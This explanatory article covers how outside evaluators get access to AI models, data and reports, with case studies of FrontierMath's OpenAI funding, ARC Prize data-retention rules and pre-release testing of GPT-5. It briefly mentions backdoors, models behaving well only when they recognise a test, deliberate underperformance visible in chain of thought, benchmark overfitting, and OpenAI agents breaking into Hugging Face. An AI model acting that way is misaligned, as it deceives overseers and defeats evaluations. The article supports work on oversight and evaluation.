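# Who may see what in outside evaluation of AI: access to models, data and unpublished reports

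## What outside evaluators need to see and why companies withhold it

Outside evaluation of AI means that organisations test AI systems they did not build and check the developers' safety claims. A language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training, and software that runs them. Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers send text and read the reply. An outsider who wants to know whether such a model would help someone build a weapon or work against its own users can therefore study only what the developer agrees to give access to.

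Developers have their own reasons to invite outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes third-party assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". The disputes are mostly about the terms of access.

The developer has the model, the record of how its staff trained it and the results of their own tests. A third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety evidence) has skills, some claim to independence and often a stock of unpublished test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe the conflict between the two in set notation. Let $P_M$ be the information the developer, or model owner, wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information the evaluator requires from the developer. If the sets overlap, $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$, there is a privacy problem.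 The problem is mutual if the developer also requires something the evaluator wants to keep private, $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$.

That second overlap arises because a developer's security staff want to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds. The easy way to check is to log everything the evaluator sends, including the test questions, which the developer rarely needs for their own sake. If those questions then end up in training data, the next model's score measures memory. Knowing how a test works can be enough to spoil it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose software recognised the US emissions test from cues such as steering-wheel position and speed, and ran the emission controls in a weaker mode the rest of the time.

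Funders and data holders are also involved. A funder, which may be a foundation, a government or the developer, pays for a test or a research programme and may want the data or results in return. A data holder, such as a hospital or a social platform, has records that researchers cannot produce themselves. When a funder pays for a programme that serves people, such as patients, the records are about those people. They have a stake in who reads the records, but they may not be party to the contract that decides who can.

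### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for access come from software security, by way of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. An evaluator with this access can show that a model can write working malware by finding one prompt that makes it do so, but no finite number of queries can establish that no such prompt exists. Evaluators also won't see a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, until someone happens on the trigger.

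Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. A common example is log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to pick each next word or word fragment. With them, an evaluator can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without generating thousands of samples to find one. The evaluator cannot use them to determine whether the model's refusals would survive an attack computed from its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input or the weights.

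Evaluators need white-box access to compute gradients. This means access to the model's weights and activations (the values inside the model as it works) and the freedom to retrain it. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy. If a classifier that reads the model's activations cannot tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence than sample conversations that the model is not pandering to the user's politics. However, evaluators cannot learn from the weights whether the developer's own testers had already warned about the model, or how management responded.

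Evaluators need outside-the-box access, which means access to material around the model such as source code, training data, internal test results and staff. Training data can show whether a striking answer came from reasoning or recall. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing language, but Bucknall and colleagues remark that the feat would be less impressive if many such drawings were in its training data. Somebody also has to run the finished model, because documents alone will not show how it responds to a new prompt.

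Authors define these categories of access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes access to raw chain of thought, the unsummarised reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes it as grey-box. Fine-tuning, or further training, on the evaluator's own data is white-box for Casper and colleagues, grey-box for Charnock and colleagues and outside-the-box for Brundage and colleagues. So readers learn little from a company's statement that it gave "grey-box access" without a list of what the evaluator could do.

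### From the 2024 argument to graded levels

When Casper and colleagues wrote, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box, with limited documentation such as a model card (a short data sheet) for context. They argued that this access was too limited to support the conclusions people drew from the audits. The space of possible inputs is too large to cover, so results depend on which prompts the auditor thinks of. An auditor also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, and can learn little from a failed test about what caused the failure. Perhaps their strongest evidence was that researchers had produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model, with full white-box access, and then used them against the two closed models. They also feared that weak audits would do harm by raising public trust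 without good reason.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests give concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, work regardless of its internal design, and carry fewer of the risks of deeper access. Both papers leave room for stronger access, so they disagree mostly about when an audit needs it. White-box access lets evaluators search more widely for failures, but it does not certify that there are none. Casper and colleagues concede that the tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has scaled a thorough analysis to a large model.

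In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to specify what access an evaluator should get and when. They started from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. They proposed three access levels, each including the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries, versions from during training, helpful-only versions (without training to refuse harmful requests), chain of thought, safety filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to the filters |
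| Training data | Topics excluded, dual-use topics included, areas covered in safety training | As AL1 | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how staff selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and permissions | Adds non-public tool configurations and run-time settings | Adds the design of the software that turns the model into an agent |
| Internal tests | Assertions about the company's own results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
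| Safeguards | List of measures, filter design, performance figures | As AL1 | Adds filter thresholds, safety datasets, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 where a release decision depends on the result or where privacy-preserving tools make white-box work safe. The dimensions are separate because a company can be generous in one and restrictive in another, and generosity in one does not always make up for restrictions in another. An evaluator who can only query the model will have great difficulty finding a backdoor, even with the full training set. Extensive documentation is of little use to a team that has only a week to read it. If evaluators have full transcripts of internal tests and enough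 time to read them, the transcripts can help show whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

The paper's taxonomy of access time ranges from none before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The 20-day figure comes from the Code, but Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper is a little inconsistent about AL1, which its text describes as offering "minimal time" but its table gives the same 20 days as AL2. Either way, the level it equates with current best practice includes more time than some prominent evaluators were getting.

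Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. It does not give evaluators the model's weights, and they think existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements, can cover the remaining risk. The precedents they cite come from separate occasions, with fine-tuning allowed on one and log-probabilities shared on another, so they are better evidence that each kind of access is feasible than that any company has offered them all together. The security argument seems sound to me only up to a point, because researchers have used log-probabilities to recover parts of a model's architecture. Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements could plausibly contain that risk.

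In the same month, Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators were still mostly limited to black-box queries at the developer's discretion. In the deeper pilots they knew of, evaluators also got some chain of thought, helpful-only versions of the model, limited internal documents and one staff interview. Their own scale of audit assurance levels grades confidence in a finding rather than access. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

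By November 2026 that had begun to change. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on need. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that one of the four, Goodfire, will analyse model internals. So far these are only terms on paper, and critics already find them narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. The 2024 paper's description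 of practice is now out of date, but its argument about how little black-box evidence can prove still holds.

### Why companies withhold

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows the company to withhold information on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Such phrases cover several worries that call for different remedies. Limiting what the evaluator sees protects information from the evaluator and from anyone who hacks the evaluator or later hires its staff, while limiting what the evaluator publishes protects it from everyone else.

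Protecting trade secrets requires both confidentiality clauses and limits on what evaluators can see. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival would gain much from learning a competitor's architecture or training recipe. A confidentiality clause keeps the recipe out of a public report, but it is less effective at stopping evaluators from using what they learned at one company in their work for the next, perhaps unintentionally. Only limiting what they see prevents that. Casper and colleagues respond that developers already run a greater risk of this kind with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

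A publication clause does not prevent model theft, because the harm comes from copying the weights. The remedy is to let evaluators work on the weights without holding them. In what Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access, the evaluator submits an analysis and the developer runs it on its own servers, where the parameters remain. Another option is a secure enclave, which is isolated hardware whose operator cannot read the data inside. Withholding the weight file is not enough by itself, because someone may be able to reconstruct the parameters from certain combinations of weights and activations.

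Limiting publication is a better way to handle dangerous findings than limiting what evaluators see. An evaluator who is judging a safeguard has to see the prompt that defeats it, while the public can learn that the safeguard failed without getting the prompt. Evaluators still pose some risk, since a malicious one could use a helpful-only model to mount a cyberattack. Accidents happen too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that test set-ups and controls at two outside testing partners had allowed its models to act beyond the intended boundaries. Better containment looks like the better fix, because withholding the more dangerous versions might prevent some such incidents but would mean never measuring what those versions can do.

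Training sets may include users' personal data, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the EU's data protection regulation can obstruct private transfers of such data as well as public release. An evaluator who may only ask whether a given item is in the dataset can check for a copyrighted book, but can hardly search for harmful material that nobody has yet identified. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, can also discourage private sharing. A company that shows a privileged document to an outsider risks losing the protection, even if the outsider keeps the document confidential.

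Staff time is the most mundane reason to withhold access, but a real one. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. A narrower or shorter evaluation reduces that work, but a right to vet the report adds to it. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison and standard terms to reduce the time both sides spend negotiating.

Casper and colleagues add that companies may resist deeper access because it could reveal poor performance or careless risk management, damaging their reputation and possibly exposing them to legal liability. Contracts are unlikely to state this motive, but limits on what evaluators can see and publish both serve it well. It justifies secrecy less than the other motives do, since evaluation is largely meant to reveal such failings. An outsider who sees a redaction "for security" may be unable to tell which motive is behind it.

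### To see, to copy, to publish, to approve

Access to material can include the rights to see it, take away a copy and publish conclusions from it, and a contract can grant an evaluator some of these rights without the others. The developer may keep a right to approve what the evaluator publishes.

In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, outside evaluators saw far more than the public was told. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently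 disclose the redactions. Apollo's later terms, as thezvi quotes them, also allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This difference in terms matters a lot to readers, regardless of how much the evaluators saw.

A developer that hosts a test can also see the evaluator's questions and keep a copy unless something prevents it. Some developers offer zero data retention, which means they promise not to store the prompts and outputs, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether it applies to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. They add that evaluators have little bargaining power, because the agreements are voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them. A developer that pays for the test has further grounds for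 making demands, and the contract has to specify whether payment entitles it to see the questions, keep a copy of them, or have a say in what the evaluator tells the public.

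## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for and owned by OpenAI

FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test set, of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. The research institute Epoch AI built it and uses it to compare AI models. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and owns the 300 problems at its core. Under the contract, Epoch may publish any model's score, but at first it could not publicly name OpenAI as its client.

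A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, but grading is quick. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, so nobody has to read a proof. A developer that holds the solutions can therefore score any experimental model in-house as often as it likes.

### The commission and the disclosure

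Epoch gave its account of the deal in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several potential funders and settled on OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. The agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but the benchmark paper did not mention OpenAI when it came out. At the time, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems.

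On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch, which had received permission shortly before, updated the paper the same day with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not state in the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions, and explained this only in January, after people had begun to complain online.

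More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems and signed non-disclosure agreements to keep them confidential. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to an online post cited by The Decoder. Epoch concedes that many did not know an AI company was the sponsor. It had agreed not to name OpenAI in public, but it acknowledges that the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so the failure to do so was its own. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later said the institute should have pushed harder for openness, particularly towards the mathematicians.

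### What OpenAI had and what Epoch kept back

A holdout set is a group of test questions that the evaluator withholds from a developer so that it can check the developer's score on unseen material. Besiroglu said that Epoch had one, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it. The January clarification supports Glazer's account, as Epoch was "finalizing" a set of 50 problems. So when OpenAI announced the o3 score, nobody could have checked it against a finished holdout set. The file name of the full collection of 300 problems includes the date 28 February 2025, so Epoch had probably completed the 50 by then.

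The holdout was also only partial, because OpenAI would own these 50 problems too and would receive the questions, though not the solutions. Epoch also withheld some questions from Tier 4, a later and harder set of 50 problems that OpenAI funded too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) reports how the private problems were divided, excluding the twelve that Epoch had made public.

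| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | What only Epoch has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 questions with solutions |

Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Nat McAleese of OpenAI publicly made a broader claim, that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. A ban on training may not rule out that kind of use. A developer can leave the problems out of its training data but still test each experimental model on them and keep the changes that raise the score. The model's score will then overstate how well it does on new mathematics problems.

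### Why o3 scored 25% in December and 10% in April

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On 18 April Epoch published its own result, about 10%. Much of the drop from the December score probably has ordinary explanations, but it looked like confirmation to the many people who had suspected that OpenAI's access to the problems explained the earlier score.

The December score came from a different, prerelease version of the model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI told viewers the company had since optimised the model for cost and everyday usefulness.

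The amount of computation also differed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did far more work on each problem before answering. That score made the headlines, but BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower one that matches Epoch's. OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and retry. Epoch had no part in those runs and could only guess at the set-up. In November 2025, Epoch made its own limit on how much text a model may process per problem ten times higher, because models kept reaching the old one.

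Epoch suggests another possible cause, which is that OpenAI may have tested o3 on a November 2024 set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. This difference cannot easily explain the whole drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 earlier problems, and o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the new ones, it would still have scored between 15% and 16%.

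OpenAI's o3 also scored much lower at release than in preview on ARC-AGI, a benchmark that OpenAI did not own, which supports the explanation that model version and compute account for the difference in scores. ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that does not give its sponsors the unpublished puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the preview of o3 scored 76% on the first edition's semi-private set at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task. The released o3, at its medium setting, scored 53%.

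OpenAI's smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap on FrontierMath, scoring 32% in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch's, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. That suggests a lasting difference in how the two organisations run the test, though it is also consistent with overfitting. Epoch's 10% score for o3 cannot show which explanation is right, because it combines problems whose solutions OpenAI had with problems whose solutions it did not. Epoch has to score the two groups separately to look for an effect of access to the solutions.

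### How large a holdout needs to be

Suppose a model solves 40% of 250 problems its developer has seen and 30% of 50 it has not. Ten points looks like a lot. But a different 50 problems of the same difficulty would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary for that reason. With success rates $p_s$ and $p_u$ on $n_s$ seen and $n_u$ unseen problems, it is

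$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s} + \frac{p_u(1-p_u)}{n_u}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{250} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.072$$

or about 7 points. The gap is only 1.4 standard errors. If access made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +24 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage at all and with a huge one.

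A 10-point gap must be about 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual 5% threshold, which requires a holdout of about 130 problems. But if access really adds 10 points, the measured gap will fall below 10 about half the time, so a holdout of that size would detect the effect only about half the time. To detect it four times in five, Epoch would need about 670 unseen problems alongside the 250 seen ones. Two equal groups of about 350 would achieve the same with fewer problems in total.

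A 10-point gap would have fallen short of the threshold however the 300 problems were divided, because even with 150 seen and 150 unseen the standard error is 5.5 points. A holdout of 50 can detect that a model has memorised the answers in bulk, since that might produce a gap of 30 or 40 points, but it will usually miss a modest advantage.

The example is close to a real result. On Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 that Epoch held out. The standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant, as Epoch says.

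On Tier 4, by contrast, two OpenAI models did better on the problems OpenAI didn't have. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it lacked. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18% and 50%, from which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". That is true, but the scores don't rule out over-fitting. A developer's access to problems shouldn't make its model do worse on them, and the gap for GPT-5.2 Pro is more than two standard errors (a rough measure with so few problems). This hints that the 20 held-out problems are easier. If they are, the difference in difficulty could hide a real advantage on the other 28.

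Models from other developers could help separate the two effects. Anthropic and Google have neither group of problems, so if their models also score 30 points higher on the 20, difficulty explains the gap. If the gap is smaller for OpenAI's models, that would suggest that access helped. This comparison also has sampling error, so it would need more problems than Tier 4 has.

Epoch's mistakes offer another check. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. If a model had given an old reference answer that was wrong, that would suggest it had seen the answer, unless a solver might naturally make the same error.

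### Arguments over the contract

Epoch's first defence is that commissioned work usually belongs to the client. Hundreds of problems at this level are expensive, and Epoch had looked for other backers. The contract also lets Epoch test any model on the problems and publish the result without OpenAI's approval. Epoch did this in April 2025, publishing a score for o3 that was less than half of OpenAI's headline figure. Glazer had said in January that he personally believed the 25% was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

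The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a holdout is a sham if the developer has the questions. If Epoch can find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, he argued, OpenAI can pay others to do the same, or pay the original authors for their solutions. He is right that the arrangement permits this, but he offers no evidence that OpenAI did it. His objection applies to the 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, but not to the 20 Tier 4 problems whose questions Epoch also kept. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch did run its own test and published an unflattering score of 10%. But that score came from the full private set, whereas Glazer had promised a test on problems to which OpenAI had no prior exposure.

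OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath is hard to enforce. The agreement is verbal, so the parties could dispute what it covers, in particular whether OpenAI may use the benchmark to choose between experimental models. A written agreement would make breaking the promise legally riskier, but Epoch would still need to see OpenAI's training data and internal experiments to know whether the company had complied.

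The contributors have a separate complaint, which would be valid even if OpenAI never misused the problems. Some mathematicians would write problems for an independent test but not for an AI company, and those who didn't know OpenAI was the sponsor couldn't make that choice. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

The arrangement also put other developers at a disadvantage. Epoch can run their models on the problems but cannot give them the questions or answers without OpenAI's written permission, so only OpenAI could practise on the test. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. A developer could evidently reach the top without the problems by then, but this does not show whether, or how much, having them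 helped OpenAI in December 2024.

Epoch AI's dealings with other companies show that a company can pay for an evaluation without owning the benchmark. xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%, noting that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems. Epoch also tested Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates several AI agents. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's workspaces during the test, and that the system answered 23 of the 48 problems correctly.

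### What Epoch discloses now

The benchmark's current version, dated 12 June 2026, has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of the 338 are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has a notice that links to a fuller conflict-of-interest statement and reads: "FrontierMath was developed with funding from OpenAI, who has exclusive access to a subset". By the counts in the table above, which are for the previous version, OpenAI had the solutions to about four-fifths of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 and nearly three-fifths of those in Tier 4. Epoch has since removed twelve problems, so these shares may have changed slightly.

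The notice gives readers the main fact they lacked in November 2024. The post on GPT-5.4 is better still because it puts the counts and the separate scores next to the headline result.

### ARC Prize and the problem of sending out the questions

Even an evaluator that owns its benchmark outright has to send the questions to the companies it tests, because the strongest models run on those companies' servers. This applies even to the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch holds out. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on OpenAI's ChatGPT website.

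The ARC Prize Foundation designed its procedures with this weakness in mind. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows the test taker a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two unpublished sets of 120 tasks each. The foundation uses the fully private set for a competition in which entrants submit their programs, so it doesn't have to send the questions to a developer. It uses the other set to test commercial models and calls it semi-private, because it has to send those tasks to outside companies.

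In *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation requires every company whose model it tests to agree to zero data retention. If the company complies, its staff cannot later find the puzzles in a log and work out the solutions. This shortens the puzzles' exposure but does not prevent it, because the servers still have to read them, and the foundation accepts that some leakage may occur over time. The foundation also turns off web search during tests, because a model might otherwise put the text of a puzzle into a search query.

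Retention terms matter more for ARC than they would for FrontierMath. At least two members of the public with no special training solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so a company that kept the questions could easily get the answers. A company that had a FrontierMath question but not its solution would still need a specialist to work on it for hours or days.

The foundation replaces its puzzles about once a year and tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores catch up, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. A closing gap doesn't prove a leak, because the gap also closes when a model becomes good enough to solve nearly everything. AI companies may donate money or computing credits, but sponsors get no access to unpublished tasks and cannot delay results. When the foundation tests a model before its public release,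 it publishes the score within 30 days of that release.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, an evaluator can test the model without sending the developer any data. Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, a separate hosting company, for data security. Evaluators of closed models don't have this option, and the developer can change its terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required users to let it keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days to help it detect misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and had no opt-out. Anthropic said it would not train new models on the data.

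The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation said it would post scores if it could test the model without handing over its questions. Its refusal protected the puzzles but left the public without a verified score for a leading model. Business customers also objected to the retention rule. In September, Anthropic introduced a system with Fable 5.1 that, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, offers them the same privacy as zero data retention.

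## Testing unreleased models under confidentiality agreements

Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation can usually wait until a model is on sale and then test it much as a customer would. An evaluator who wants to find dangers before the public gets the model needs earlier access. Developers normally grant this under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

In early 2024 few outside evaluators had access to unreleased models. The blog AI Lab Watch complained in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. It found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had apparently let the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test Gemini, but only with the safety training in place and without fine-tuning the model. AI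 Lab Watch thought red-teaming, in which invited experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, was a poor substitute, because a red-teamer typically spends about ten hours with a model, while specialist evaluators bring tests that took them something like 10,000 hours to develop.

The complaint is now out of date. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists eleven evaluation reports that METR has produced in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic since August 2024. Not all of them preceded the model's release. The number fell from six in 2025 to two in 2026, as METR did more reviews of developers' own evidence about risk.

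### What the testers of GPT-5 received

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming it, an average of about twelve hours each, much as AI Lab Watch had described. As part of this work, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking the links between ChatGPT and other services. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed some safeguards before release.

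A smaller group of specialists ran their own tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists SecureBio for biology, METR for automated AI research and sabotage, Apollo Research for deception, and the British and American government institutes, among others. Its account of the terms of this testing relies heavily on what the companies told it.

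OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints (copies saved during development) of GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and later gave them the launch candidates. It had described the same practice for its earlier o3 model in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Evaluators need an early copy to have time to set up their tests and correct mistakes, but OpenAI may keep training the model, so they also need a launch candidate to check whether their findings still hold.

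OpenAI also supplied versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. Testing with the ordinary filters on shows what a normal user could get, while testing without them shows whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests. A helpful-only version shows what the model could do for someone who had got past both the filters and the refusals. These were the deepest forms of access that any evaluator had, and not every evaluator had all of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that several organisations could read the chain of thought directly, which can expose a model that underperforms on purpose. AI Lab Watch had also wanted evaluators to be able to fine-tune models, but neither description of the GPT-5 tests mentions this.

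The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. The outside tests ended after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. The findings could still affect the public release, but not the earlier decision to let staff use the model.

The Future of Life Institute collected similar details for other models of 2025:

| Model | Deepest access to the model | Longest test | Storage of prompts and outputs | Publication by evaluators |
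|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | 2–3 weeks | Zero retention on request, if feasible | After review; free for independent tests of the released model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Pre-release snapshot | Not given | Zero retention | After review and possible redaction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Filters off | 3–5 weeks | None | Google staff write the reports |
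| Grok 4 (xAI) | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 5 weeks | None | After review and possible redaction |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not given | None | Free after release |

xAI looks generous here, but neither it nor Google named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them whether the description is right.

### Zero data retention for testers

Testers of GPT-5 had to ask for zero data retention, and OpenAI promised it only where it was "technically feasible" before release. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also promises business customers that its staff will not review their prompts or responses. The published terms for testers include no way to verify such a promise, a problem that Bucknall and colleagues had already raised.

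Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests unless the evaluator expressly agrees.

Retention terms do not protect questions that the evaluator gives to the developer. The GPT-5 system card reports that OpenAI itself ran a test of 350 held-out virology questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. OpenAI needed the questions to run the test, so "held-out" can only mean that it kept them out of training.

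Developers also have a safety reason to keep logs. OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately, but some serious misuse is visible only across several. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An evaluator's traffic may well trigger such a system, because someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends much the same prompts as someone planning one.

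### From first contact to publication

A developer begins by choosing an evaluator and a question for it to answer. In its report on outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three purposes. In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining how it got from the results to a claim of safety. In robustness testing, the evaluator uses its own methods or attacks the safeguards. In supplementation, the evaluator provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

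This choice can narrow the test before it starts. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outsiders to review this experiment because few of them had the infrastructure to run one themselves. Their advice changed the final procedure, but they were improving OpenAI's experiment rather than designing their own.

The evaluator then signs the NDA and has to satisfy the developer that the evaluator's security is adequate. Under OpenAI's terms, the contract is confidential, though OpenAI published some excerpts from it in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out.

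The developer then supplies the model. By default, OpenAI offers versions intended for the public and gives deeper access when a test requires it, though evaluators and OpenAI may disagree about what a test requires. The software around the model also affects results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many older evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that works as an agent may do much better with the right tools, so an evaluator without them could underestimate it. A low daily usage limit can have the same effect because it allows fewer attempts. Google sets usage limits separately for each testing partner.

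The release date also limits how long evaluators have. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 4 November 2025 and delivered preliminary findings ten days later. SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days in April 2026. If the developer supplies a new checkpoint halfway through, the result is more relevant, but the evaluator may have to repeat work in the time left.

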